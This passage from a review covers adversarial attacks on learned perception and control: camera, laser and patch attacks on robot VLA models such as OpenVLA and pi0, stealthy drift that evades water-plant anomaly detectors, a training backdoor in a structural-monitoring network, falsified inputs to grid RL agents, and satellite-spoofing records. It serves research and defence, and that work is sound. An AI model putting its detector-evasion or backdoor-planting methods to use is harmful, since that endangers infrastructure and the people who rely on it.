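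Sato and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a wrong action. They hid a mock parked car from the lidar of a test vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used driving program, and the vehicle crashed into the mock car. According to the project page, tests of this kind were run at 5 kilometres an hour, about walking pace, to avoid damaging the facilities. Their results at 60 kilometres an hour therefore cover only what the lidar missed.

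### Printed patterns

An attacker can print, paint or project an adversarial pattern, but a physical pattern is harder to make than a digital one because the camera sees it from changing distances and angles, under changing light. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that this is a particular problem on roads, where the vehicle moves but the pattern stays the same. A robot arm at a table, with a fixed camera and steady lighting, is an easier target.

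*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed pattern on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. With the pattern in view, the arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials for each figure. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed pattern made a real arm move to a position the attacker had chosen and stay there. The arm resumed its task when the researchers removed the pattern and stopped again when they put it back.

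The second study also tested a patch with no adversarial design, a comparison that would make many attack studies easier to interpret. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of the time without a patch, 39.5 per cent with the ordinary patch, and 79.3 per cent with a physical-style adversarial patch made without access to the model's internals. Of the 56 percentage points of extra failure, about 40 therefore came from the pattern's design and 16 from having an unfamiliar object in view, which could happen to an inspection robot without any attacker.

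### Eight attacks on four robot models

Lu and colleagues tested four VLA models: OpenVLA, its later version OpenVLA-OFT, and two related models, pi0 and pi0-fast. Six of their eight attacks disturbed the camera, and the other two disturbed the microphone that picks up spoken instructions. In simulation, they imitated each attack by altering the images or audio, and they tested the camera attacks at three strengths. The robots performed four suites of household tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, which vary the layout, objects, goal and length of the task.

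OpenVLA was by far the most fragile of the four models. Strong laser blinding cut its success rate from between 54 and 88 per cent without an attack to zero on all four suites. Even the weakest blur cut it to between 2 and 11 per cent, while the other three models lost little. Stronger interference did not always do more harm. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded 35 per cent of the time with medium colour stripes from electromagnetic interference and 45 per cent with strong ones.

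Lu and colleagues attribute the other models' resilience partly to their use of several cameras, but suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast may also have memorised which actions go with which scenes. The microphone tests support the idea that a model can infer the task from the scene. With no usable instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 98 per cent of the time on the Object suite, where the scene implies the task, but only 10 per cent on the Goal suite, where the same scene can go with different instructions. A robot that completes a familiar task with a nearly blinded camera may be repeating a learned movement, which would be dangerous if someone had moved an object.

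The researchers then attacked a real arm that had two cameras and had to pick up a block and place it elsewhere. They ran ten trials for each model and attack. The arm dropped objects, struck them or the surroundings, picked up the wrong ones and moved erratically. Lu and colleagues say the results showed "strong alignment" with simulation. For pi0, the camera results look quite different:

| Camera attack | Success in simulation at the strongest setting, lowest to highest suite | Success on the real arm |
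|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 24–78% | 0 of 10 |
| Light projection | 77–98% | 1 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 81–99% | 6 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic cutting of the image | 45–95% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 40–96% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 31–83% | 1 of 10 |

Under medium-strength light projection, pi0's success rate in simulation was 75 to 98 per cent. If its true success rate on the arm had been 75 per cent, the chance of one success or none in ten trials would have been about 3 in 100,000, so bad luck can't explain the gap. Lu and colleagues do not state which strength they used on the arm, but the strongest simulated projection did no more harm than the medium one. The gap was wider still for pi0-fast, which averaged 75 per cent in simulation under the strongest camera attacks but failed all 60 camera-attack trials on the arm.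 Without an attack, it had succeeded in all ten trials on the arm.

The simulation correctly predicted that every camera attack could do harm and that pi0 would cope better than OpenVLA. It also predicted the microphone results fairly well. Given a false spoken command, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0 to 7 per cent of simulated trials and 0 of 10 on the real arm, while pi0 succeeded in 57 to 92 per cent and 9 of 10. But the simulation greatly underestimated the damage from camera attacks. The real task was different, and the models had only an hour of recorded movements to adapt to it, so they may have been less robust to begin with. Real light may also have affected the cameras in ways the altered images did not reproduce. Whatever the reason, good results in this simulator are poor evidence that a robot would withstand the same attack in a real workplace.

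### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows a network attacked inputs together with the correct response. Lu and colleagues first trained each model on clean recordings, then trained it again on a mixture in which 30 per cent of the data contained camera attacks. They chose the attacks at random from the same six types they later used for testing, at strengths from weak to strong. OpenVLA's results at medium strength were:

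| Camera attack | Spatial suite, before → after | Long suite, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | 68.2 → 78.8% | 16.4 → 42.2% |
| Light projection | 59.4 → 66.2% | 14.0 → 11.8% |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 34.8 → 72.0% | 19.4 → 34.8% |
| Electromagnetic cutting of the image | 4.6 → 35.6% | 0 → 0% |
| Laser colour stripes | 44.6 → 82.0% | 1.6 → 36.2% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.2 → 56.8% | 0 → 8.0% |

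The largest gain was on the Object suite, where OpenVLA's success under blur rose from 0 to 66.6 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT also improved under blur, from 36.2 to 92.2 per cent on the Long suite. But performance under light projection hardly improved, and on long tasks it got slightly worse, so the claim by Lu and colleagues that performance improved "across the board" is too strong. The simulated attacks had barely affected many of the pi0 results, which left those results little room to improve.

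Success on clean images fell only slightly. Lu and colleagues put the average loss at about 3 per cent, although their figures for all four models and suites average 1.4 percentage points. The loss was larger for pi0 on long tasks, where success fell from 85.2 to 77.4 per cent.

Blur weakens fine detail in a consistent way, so a network can learn to rely more on large shapes. Cutting the image may remove the object, and then training can only teach the network to guess from the rest of the scene. Lu and colleagues describe the defence as protecting against unfamiliar disturbances, but they tested it only on the six types used in training, and not on the real arm. Their simulated projections did far less damage than real ones, so training on them may not prepare a robot for real projections.

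### Combining different sensors

Using a camera and a lidar together protects against some attacks on either one, but the benefit depends on what the machine does when their readings conflict. Suppose each sensor misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames and falsely detects one in 1 per cent, and that the two sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Misses a real pedestrian | Misses one whom an attacker hides from the lidar | Brakes for nothing | Brakes when an attacker invents a pedestrian in the lidar data |
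|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports a pedestrian | 1% | 10% | About 2% | 100% |
| Brake only if both do | 19% | 100% | 0.01% | 1% |

The rule that is better at detecting hidden pedestrians is therefore more easily fooled by fake ones. Learned fusion networks weigh the evidence less crudely, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that an attack on one sensor still usually matters only if that sensor dominates the combined result.

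Cameras and lidars can also disagree when there is no attack. A camera may miss a pedestrian in the dark whom a lidar detects easily. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks that exploit this ambiguity, using mirrors instead of a laser to hide real objects from a lidar or make false ones appear. When the lidar reports a false obstacle that the camera doesn't detect, a vehicle designed to be cautious may make an emergency stop because it can't rule out a camera failure.

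Fog can degrade cameras and lidar together, so the table's figure of 1 per cent would not hold in fog. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) argues for adding radar because combining cameras with lidar often helps little once the lidar data are badly corrupted. Radar can also be spoofed, but it fails for different reasons. By contrast, a second camera did not protect Lu and colleagues' arm. Li and colleagues list the fragility of combined perception among the problems researchers have overlooked.

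### Detecting unfamiliar input and certifying an answer

A machine could also run a separate check that compares each new image with its training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. This might have flagged the plain patch that raised OpenVLA's failure rate. The check would need a very low rate of false alarms. At ten frames a second, even one false alarm per hundred frames means 360 an hour, so a practical system would probably wait for several alarms in a row, which would delay its response. Unfamiliar input is also not always harmful. Yang and Bos found detection improving in conditions where a check that reacted to snow-covered vehicles would have stopped the car.

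Defending lidar against jamming may also require the sensor's raw signal. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that points from a flooding attack are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone, so its method uses the full returning signal, as Ikeda and colleagues do for fog.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can alter a network's answer. In one method, randomised smoothing, the network classifies many copies of an image with random noise added, and the most common answer wins. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability *p*, no change smaller than

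R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixel values.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99 give an *R* of about 0.58. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this *R* covers a change to every value of about 0.15 per cent of full brightness. A patch that changes a tenth of the values by 0.5 each has a size of about 61, more than 100 times the guaranteed limit. The certificate therefore gives no protection against the printed patterns and laser blinding in these experiments.

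Other certificates cover patches by dividing the image into parts that each vote on a label. If 70 of 100 parts vote for "car" and 30 for "road", and a patch can affect at most 15 parts, "car" still wins by at least 55 to 45. This is similar to voting among separate sensors, and it fails if fog or glare affects every part at once. A certified label also doesn't guarantee a safe movement, because a car may correctly identify a pedestrian and still misjudge the distance.

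### Roads, tabletops and infrastructure

The driving results are the most relevant to infrastructure, because driverless taxis already carry passengers on public roads. But Sato and colleagues used a test vehicle, Ikeda and colleagues ran their tests in a car park, and neither group measured how a commercial taxi with its full set of sensors would respond. All the results on VLA models come from simulated household tasks or from robot arms handling objects at short range. None of the tasks involved reading a gauge in a substation, inspecting a pylon or turning a valve.

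Inspection robots may have an easier task than cars in that they have more time. A drone inspecting a pylon can hover and take another picture, or approach from a different side, while a car at 60 kilometres an hour has to act within a second or two. But another picture through the same muddy lens will be no better, and a crawler in a dark pipe may have no other view to try.

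## Experiments on water plants, power grids and their learned controllers

Researchers can't let a town's reservoir overflow to test an alarm, so they use recordings from working plants, simulations, or testbeds. A testbed is a small plant with real pumps, pipes and controllers that supplies nobody. The water testbeds described here have conventional controllers, though many of the alarms tested on them are learned. The experiments on learned grid controllers took place in simulation.

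### A water plant in a room

The best-known testbed is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a room-sized plant that purifies raw water in six stages, including chemical dosing, fine filtration and reverse osmosis, which forces water through a membrane under pressure. Six industrial controllers run the stages, with six more on standby.

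Many studies also use data recorded at SWaT without running experiments on the plant itself. The plant ran normally for seven days and then under attack for four. According to *SRLR* (2025), the recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators, and about 12 per cent of the test readings were taken during attacks. WADI, a second testbed at the same university, imitates the network that distributes water to customers.

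Urbina and colleagues rate recordings from a working plant as the best evidence on false alarms, because they contain the plant's real noise and routines. But researchers can't attack a working plant to measure the harm. They can run any attack in a simulation, but its false alarms depend on the noise its programmers chose to include. A testbed can partly measure both false alarms and harm, but attacks that would break equipment still have to be simulated. The researchers did not switch the pumps in the SWaT testbed on and off rapidly, for example, because that would have damaged them. A testbed's small tanks also fill faster than a town's reservoir, so times measured in a testbed don't apply directly to a full-sized plant.

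### Harm set against false alarms

Researchers usually test a detector by launching a set of attacks and counting how many it catches. This count is of little use for judging a detector against a stealthy attacker who knows how it works, because the count is then zero by definition, however good or bad the detector is.

Urbina and colleagues therefore measure how far this attacker can push the plant from its proper state per unit of time, and weigh that harm against the average time between false alarms. Lowering a detector's threshold reduces the harm but makes false alarms more frequent, so each detector has a trade-off curve. One detector is better than another if it allows less harm for the same time between false alarms.

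They measure false alarms in time instead of as a percentage because a small percentage can be misleading. A detector that checks the plant every second and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of checks produces about 86 false alarms a day.

### Checking each step or adding up the steps

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual, the difference between a predicted and a reported value, exceeds a threshold. Suppose it predicts a tank's next level by adding the effect of the known flows to the last reported level, with a threshold of 5 millimetres. An attacker makes the reported level fall another 4 millimetres below the true one at every step. The residual stays at 4 millimetres because each prediction starts from the previous false reading. After 60 steps the reading is 240 millimetres too low and no alarm has sounded.

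A cumulative sum keeps a record of these small discrepancies. If *r_k* is the residual at step *k*, the detector calculates

S_{k+1} = max(0, S_k + |r_k| − δ)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold τ. The subtraction, δ, stops ordinary noise from building up. With δ at 1 millimetre and τ at 10, the same drift takes the sum to 3, 6, 9 and then 12, so the alarm sounds at the fourth step, when the reading is only 16 millimetres wrong.

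An attacker who knows these settings can still raise the sum to 10 and then hold it there by adding 1 millimetre of error per step. Over 60 steps, the hidden drift is at most 60 + 10, or 70 millimetres, compared with 300 under the per-step test. The cumulative sum therefore slows the attack but does not stop it, since the drift could reach 610 millimetres over 600 steps.

If δ were zero, the sum would grow even in a healthy plant, so δ has to be larger than the average size of an ordinary residual. A noisy gauge or a poor model of the plant makes ordinary residuals larger and so requires a larger δ, which lets an attacker falsify readings by more without raising an alarm. The chi-squared test described earlier also adds up residuals, but only over a recent window.

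### What happened in the tank and the acid tests

In SWaT, the controller closes a tank's inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to make the reading 0.3 metres too low to cause an overflow. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The per-step test prevented overflow only at thresholds so tight that false alarms were frequent, while the cumulative-sum test prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

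Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. The estimate comes from only eight hours of operation without attacks, which would contain about three false alarms.

Attacks on the acid dosing were harder to detect. A pump adds acid when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. The pH is difficult to predict because it responds only after a delay. Water with a pH below 5 damages membranes and pipes. Both detectors caught a crude attack in which the sensor reported a false high pH, so the pump kept running. When the pump kept running after a command to stop but reported that it had stopped, only the cumulative-sum detector raised an alarm.

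Better models of the process delayed an attacker who adapted to the cumulative sum, but did not stop the attack. The researchers fitted three models to the plant's data. With the most detailed one, the attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 undetected; with the other two, it took less than three minutes. Five minutes might be enough for an automatic response but is short for an operator who has to find the cause.

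The researchers also tested the detectors on recordings from a large US waterworks with more than 100 controllers. The cumulative sum again left an attacker less room to hide false readings. A model that used the relation between two closely linked signals did too, as long as the attacker could falsify only one of them. The researchers calculated these results from the recordings and did not attack the waterworks.

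One study used a simulated power grid to compare false sensor readings with attacks on the equipment that carries out commands. Some controllers use integral action, which adds up past errors and keeps correcting until the measured error is gone. Integral action eventually cancelled a hidden attack on the equipment, because the sensor still showed the true frequency. It gave no lasting protection against a false sensor reading, because the controller corrected the false value and left the real frequency wrong.

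### Alarms that learn what normal looks like

A learned anomaly detector replaces the engineer's equations with a model trained on recordings of the plant. One common design is the autoencoder, a network that compresses all the readings into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the readings from that list. It learns the usual relations between the readings from normal data. When those relations change, the rebuilt readings no longer match the originals, and a large difference triggers the alarm. Other designs forecast the next readings and compare the forecast with the actual readings.

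Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision, *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, *R*, the share of attack readings that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports about 0.98 on SWaT for a network small enough for plant hardware, compared with about 0.88 and 0.94 for two earlier detectors. The way researchers calculate F1 can affect the score as much as the detector does.

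Some studies use point adjustment, which credits a detector with finding every reading in an attack once it has flagged one of them. *RoCA* (2025) found that, with this adjustment, a simple baseline beat many deep networks on SWaT. An alarm that flags 1 per cent of all readings at random shows how this can happen. If every attack lasts at least 500 readings, the alarm has at least a 99 per cent chance of flagging one or more readings in any given attack. With 12 per cent of readings under attack, its F1 score is about 0.96 with the adjustment and 0.02 without it, although the alarm uses no information about the plant.

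Long attacks distort the F1 score even without point adjustment. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) counts 35 attack periods in SWaT, one of which lasted ten hours. At one reading a second, that attack accounts for about two-thirds of all attack readings. A detector that found only this attack and raised no false alarms would score about 0.8 while missing the other 34. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) warns about this effect and notes that F1 also penalises a detector for raising no alarm at the start of an attack, before the plant has begun to behave abnormally.

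The choice of threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) searches for the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, which requires labelled attacks, and an operator has no recordings of future attacks. *PhaseNet++* (2026) sets the threshold more realistically, so that 1 per cent of normal validation data exceeds it, and does not apply point adjustment. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) identifies another problem, leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and makes the model's results impossible to reproduce elsewhere.

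Attacks are also far more common in these datasets than in a working plant. If a detector flagged 90 per cent of attack readings and 1 per cent of normal ones, about 92 per cent of its alarms would be correct on SWaT, but only about 1 per cent would be correct in a plant that is under attack for one hour a year.

### Readings chosen to look normal

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker who was already disturbing a plant could hide the disturbance from a learned detector by changing some of the reported readings. They tested autoencoders and two other kinds of network on water data.

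Replaying old readings hid an attack when the attacker controlled every sensor. In a simulated water network with 43 sensor signals, the replay had to cover at least 40 of them to work. With fewer, the recorded readings were inconsistent with the live ones, and the detector flagged more of the attack than it did without the replay. The relations between sensors therefore helped protect against a crude attacker.

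Protection was much weaker against false readings made to fit the detector's model of normal operation. On the WADI data, the autoencoder originally flagged 68 per cent of the attack readings. An attacker who knew the detector and altered the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors reduced this to 12 per cent. Another attacker, who controlled all the sensors but did not know the detector's design, reduced it to 31 per cent by training a separate network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. As in the proofs about power grids, false readings go undetected if they fit the detector's model, which here is whatever the network has learned.

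Although recall was 12 per cent, operators might have noticed more than 12 per cent of the attacks, because a single alarm could be enough to alert them. The concealed attacks also still stood out somewhat, since the detector flagged only about 1 per cent of normal readings. Erba and colleagues also ran a live trial on WADI, which is more direct evidence. The detector caught four of five physical disturbances when nobody concealed them and none when the attackers did. The attackers could change all the readings, and the researchers simulated those changes in software.

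More recent work examines attacks that obey physical rules. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) found that the rules linking a plant's readings help the system resist attacks that ignore them but leave it vulnerable to attacks designed to respect them. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that a detector's high score on clean data is not evidence of robustness. *FEVA-ICS* (2026) proposes a standard benchmark that tests detectors with altered but physically plausible inputs.

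Physical laws should still limit the damage, since water can't appear in a tank without flowing in. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) states that nobody measures how much a strict conservation law reduces an attacker's options. Urbina and colleagues' tank experiment comes close to such a measurement, because its detector used the conservation of water and the researchers measured the harm that remained possible. Researchers seldom test learned detectors in an equivalent way.

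### A test of slow changes that has yet to report

Argonne National Laboratory in the United States is preparing such a test for nuclear equipment. In *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (2025), Blakely, Li and colleagues compared four kinds of learned detector using Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, an experimental plant for reactor components. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) describes how the group inserted attack scenarios into data from 214 of the plant's sensors and settings.

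*Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026), a set of slides published by Sandia National Laboratories, presents a new project's hypothesis that detectors miss changes that are acceptable one reading at a time but large in total. Under this hypothesis, all five main types of detector in the study share this weakness however carefully engineers tune them, because each looks at one timescale and one kind of change. For example, a temperature that rises by 0.05 degrees every 30 seconds is 6 degrees higher after an hour.

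To test this, the team trains detectors on 134 days of plant data. It then alters one-hour stretches of data at four levels of severity, from changes within the plant's observed range to changes that break the laws of physics. A separate program checks the altered readings against ten physical rules for a cold trap, a device that removes impurities from liquid-metal coolant. The rules include limits on temperature, on how fast each sensor's reading can change and on how far neighbouring sensors can differ. The team runs each test with and without these rules. If a detector works only without them, it has been relying on impossible readings that a careful attacker would avoid.

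In April 2026 the team was still generating the attacks and had not yet trained the detectors, so the slides contain no detection results. Blakely planned 120 main experiments for May. The hypothesis is plausible because a per-step test has this weakness, but one of the detectors in the slides, a network that forecasts 15 minutes ahead, might do better.

### A weakness planted during training

An attacker who can alter a neural network's training data can plant a backdoor instead of crafting readings later. The backdoor makes the network give a wrong answer whenever a chosen pattern, called a trigger, is present. The network otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary acceptance tests may not reveal the backdoor.

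*SHM* (2026), an account from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a backdoor in structural health monitoring, which uses vibrations to find defects in bridges, rails and industrial equipment. The researchers attached sensors to a metal plate and trained a network to estimate the position and size of defects. When they placed a physical object on the plate as the trigger, the network failed to report a real defect correctly in more than 80 per cent of cases. The failure rate was above 90 per cent when they added the trigger digitally.

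The physical result matters because an object on the plate changes how vibrations travel around the defect, which could have stopped the trigger from working. CEA-List does not report how often the same object misled a network without a backdoor, so the figure may include errors caused by ordinary interference rather than the backdoor. The researchers have presented preliminary results at a workshop and are preparing a full paper. The network only monitors the plate and does not control anything, but if one were used on a bridge, a missed defect could leave the damaged bridge open to traffic.

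### Controllers that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each result. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that bring high rewards. False observations disrupt this rule without changing the plant itself. If *s* is the true state, η the false part of the observation and π the policy, the agent chooses

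a = π(s + η)

but the plant responds from the true state, *s*. The action changes the plant, and the agent makes its next choice from another false observation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the effects compound over time, unlike a single misread image.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested an agent that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how a grid is connected. The agent is meant to advise a human operator, but it acted alone in the simulation. The grid had 14 buses, and they averaged results over 35 runs of up to 28 simulated days. They falsified only the agent's inputs and measured how long the grid ran before failing.

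Infrequent random errors did little damage. With a 20 per cent chance of a new error at each five-minute step, the grid lasted about 95 per cent as long as it did without errors. When an attacker altered the inputs by up to 10 per cent at every step, in the directions that made the agent's best action look worst, survival time and total reward stayed above 90 per cent of normal.

The third attacker was another reinforcement-learning agent, trained to choose when and what to falsify. It reduced survival time and total reward to less than 30 per cent of normal, although it changed only about 53 of every 1,000 actions. Random errors at every step changed about 34 actions per 1,000 and did less harm. The harm therefore seems to depend more on which actions an attacker changes, and when, than on how often the inputs are wrong.

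The comparison is not entirely even, because the trained attacker could exceed the 10 per cent limit on its subtler changes by replacing up to three inputs with zero or a very large number. A basic check might have removed such values before they reached the agent. Tjhay and colleagues also used a very small grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a 14-bus grid, also found that agents struggled against adversaries. It describes the gap between these test grids and real ones as a significant challenge.

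### What robust training gained and cost

Adversarial training, which made some robot models more resistant to camera attacks, can also be used on a controller by feeding it false observations while it learns. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* explains that very strong attacks can make the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing useful, while weak attacks don't make it robust.

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) tested a learned controller against falsified voltage readings on a simulated local grid with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Every hour, the agent adjusted inverters, batteries and other equipment to keep each voltage within 5 per cent of its nominal value. The attacker had full knowledge of the agent's neural network and could shift each voltage reading by up to 10 per cent of nominal. A voltage at the upper limit could therefore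 appear to be at the lower limit, and the correct response would be the opposite of the one the reading indicated.

The researchers used a simple attack that calculates its changes once and a stronger one that refines them repeatedly. Each row of the table covers 50 simulated days. Rewards closer to zero are better. A violation is a voltage outside the permitted range at one hourly step.

| How the agent was trained | Attack during the test | Average reward | Voltage violations |
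|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Without attacks | Simple | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Without attacks | Refined | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| With simple attacks | Simple | −9.43 | 0 |
| With simple attacks | Refined | −10.35 | 257 |
| With refined attacks | Simple | −9.16 | 0 |
| With refined attacks | Refined | −8.49 | 0 |

The simple attack lowered the reward more, but the refined one caused almost twice as many violations. The reward also counts power losses and equipment changes, so a single overall score can hide the failures that matter most for safety.

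Training with refined attacks eliminated violations under both kinds of attack. The agent trained this way earned a reward of −6.73 on true readings, slightly better than the ordinary agent's −7.11. False readings lowered its reward to −8.49 under the refined attack and −9.16 under the simple one. It also made 6.24 equipment changes an hour under the refined attack and 8.69 under the simple one. Frequent switching wears out equipment, but Chung and Zhang give no switching figure for the ordinary agent, so the extra wear from robust training is unknown. They acknowledge that robust training takes more computing and may slow learning slightly.

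The improvement may be so large partly because the ordinary agent was weak to begin with. It caused 650 violations even with accurate readings, while the robust agent caused none with false ones. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks made the agent explore more situations during training, so some of the gain may come from better training overall. They tested the robust agents only on the two kinds of attack used in training, at the same maximum strength.

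The false voltages also did not have to agree with one another. In a real control centre, the residual test might reject readings that fit no possible state of the grid before they reached the agent. An attacker who had to pass that test would have fewer options, but the agent has not trained on attacks that pass it.

### Learned control in buildings

Learned controllers are less risky in buildings, because rooms warm slowly and mistakes are usually easy to reverse. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that sets cooling valves every five minutes with help from a program that forecasts each room's conditions. The researchers proved a limit on how much any single corrupt reading can change the forecast, and they checked the forecaster on 18 months of data. The paper notes that real installations of such agents are still few.

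Conventional controllers can also account for false data. *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tested one on a simulated building whose cooling system had to follow a target for its power use. The controller plans ahead with a model of the building and includes a margin for attacks that occur with a limited probability. Under false data injection, its tracking error was more than 25 per cent smaller than that of an earlier attack-resistant controller.

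The limit in *From Data to Valves* protects well against an occasional wild reading, but a stuck thermometer produces a false reading every time. The forecaster keeps three days of readings, or 864 per sensor at five-minute intervals. If each reading could move the forecast by at most 0.01 degrees, a sensor stuck for three days could move it by more than 8 degrees in the worst case.

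## Records of satellite navigation interference in service

In several parts of the world, ships and airliners in ordinary service now encounter false satellite signals like those used in the trials described earlier, mostly because armed forces transmit them to throw drones and missiles off course. Nearly all the craft in the published records had human crews and conventional navigation equipment, and no series counts machines with learned controllers separately. The records therefore give an idea of how often a machine in these areas could receive a false position, but not of how a learned controller would respond.

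### How broadcasts reveal a false position

Ships of more than 300 gross tons and all passenger ships must carry the automatic identification system (AIS), which the Seto ferry uses to locate other vessels. AIS broadcasts a ship's identity, speed, course and position, and the position comes from the ship's satellite receiver. A ship whose receiver follows false signals therefore broadcasts a false position, and researchers can search recordings of these broadcasts for movements that no ship could make. Airliners have a similar system called ADS-B.

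Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for satellite navigation interference in the broadcasts of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. A Kalman filter predicted each ship's next position from its earlier ones. The software flagged any report that was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. If at least 70 per cent of the reports in half an hour were flagged, the software recorded an episode, which ended after two hours without a flagged report.

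An impossible track can also result from a faulty transmitter, two ships using the same identity number, or a crew falsifying its position to evade sanctions. Raymaker and colleagues therefore looked for areas where the tracks of several ships went wrong together. They found 31 and consider the evidence of spoofing strong in 22, though they graded the areas themselves and knew where each one was. Outside evidence supports 13 of the 22. In the other nine, the main evidence is the pattern of the tracks. In the Gulf of Mexico, for example, the positions of almost 200 ships jumped at the same time on 31 December 2024. Ships in a typical area sailed under about 30 different flags, which makes a joint deception by their crews unlikely.

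The software found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, about 0.7 per cent of those examined. Half the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less, and 54 per cent of the affected ships had only one episode. But the number of ships counted as affected depends heavily on the rule. At the peak in the Gulf of Mexico, 13 ships met the 70 per cent rule, but 1,196 sent at least one implausible position.

### What the broadcasts miss

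Raymaker and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on spoofing, because the rules exclude small shifts, short episodes and interference that affects only one ship. But the 2,663 ships include some with faulty transmitters or falsified broadcasts. Counting only the areas with outside evidence leaves more than 1,000 ships.

The method would also have missed the attack on the yacht in the Mediterranean trial. A false drift of half a metre per second changes a ship's apparent speed by only about 1 knot, and the filter adjusts to each new report, so the gap would never approach 5 kilometres. The captain corrected for the apparent drift, so the broadcasts would have shown the yacht on course. Such counts are therefore better at detecting crude interference than the gradual kind that is most likely to deceive a navigator.

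Raymaker and colleagues do not count jamming, because it usually leaves a gap in the broadcasts instead of a false track. A gap can also mean that the crew switched the transmitter off.

Ships and aircraft provide data only where they travel. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) describes a project that uses satellite receivers already mounted on mobile phone towers, which could monitor a whole country continuously. Fixed receivers can also help identify the source of interference. In *Chasing Lightning*, Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) used signal strength and arrival times measured at ground stations to trace scores of brief interference events over Europe, Greenland and Canada since 2019 to Russian early-warning satellites. Ship broadcasts can't be used this way because they contain the position the receiver calculated, not the signal it received.

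### Events, ships and flights

Adding the figures for events, ships and flights together would count the same interference several times, because one transmitter can affect all of them. A tanker that loses its position three times on Monday and twice on Tuesday counts as five events but one ship, and an airliner that crosses the same area twice counts as two flights.

The main aviation figures come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, which collects incident reports from airlines and, separately, data recorded automatically in flight. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) gives both for the same 21 months. For northern Europe, GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* summarises a report by six governments to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. For the Gulf, Hunt's *Ships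 and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* gives figures from Windward and Lloyd's List Intelligence, two companies that sell shipping data.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reports, in Faqir | January 2023 to September 2024 | Reported interference events | 36,253 |
| Flight data, in Faqir | January 2023 to September 2024 | Recorded losses of the GPS signal | 998,073 |
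| Six governments, in GPS World | January to April 2025 | Flights affected | Nearly 123,000 |
| Raymaker and colleagues | Late November 2024 to early February 2025 | Episodes of impossible movement | 17,936 |
| Windward, in Hunt | 28 February 2026 | Ships affected | More than 1,100 |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence, in Hunt | 28 February to 3 March 2026 | Interference events | 1,735, on 655 ships |

ICAO's *RASG-MID Annual Safety Report 2020-2024* attributes the figure of 36,253 interference reports to IATA, though news coverage often credits ICAO. About 71 per cent of the reports concerned jamming and the rest spoofing.

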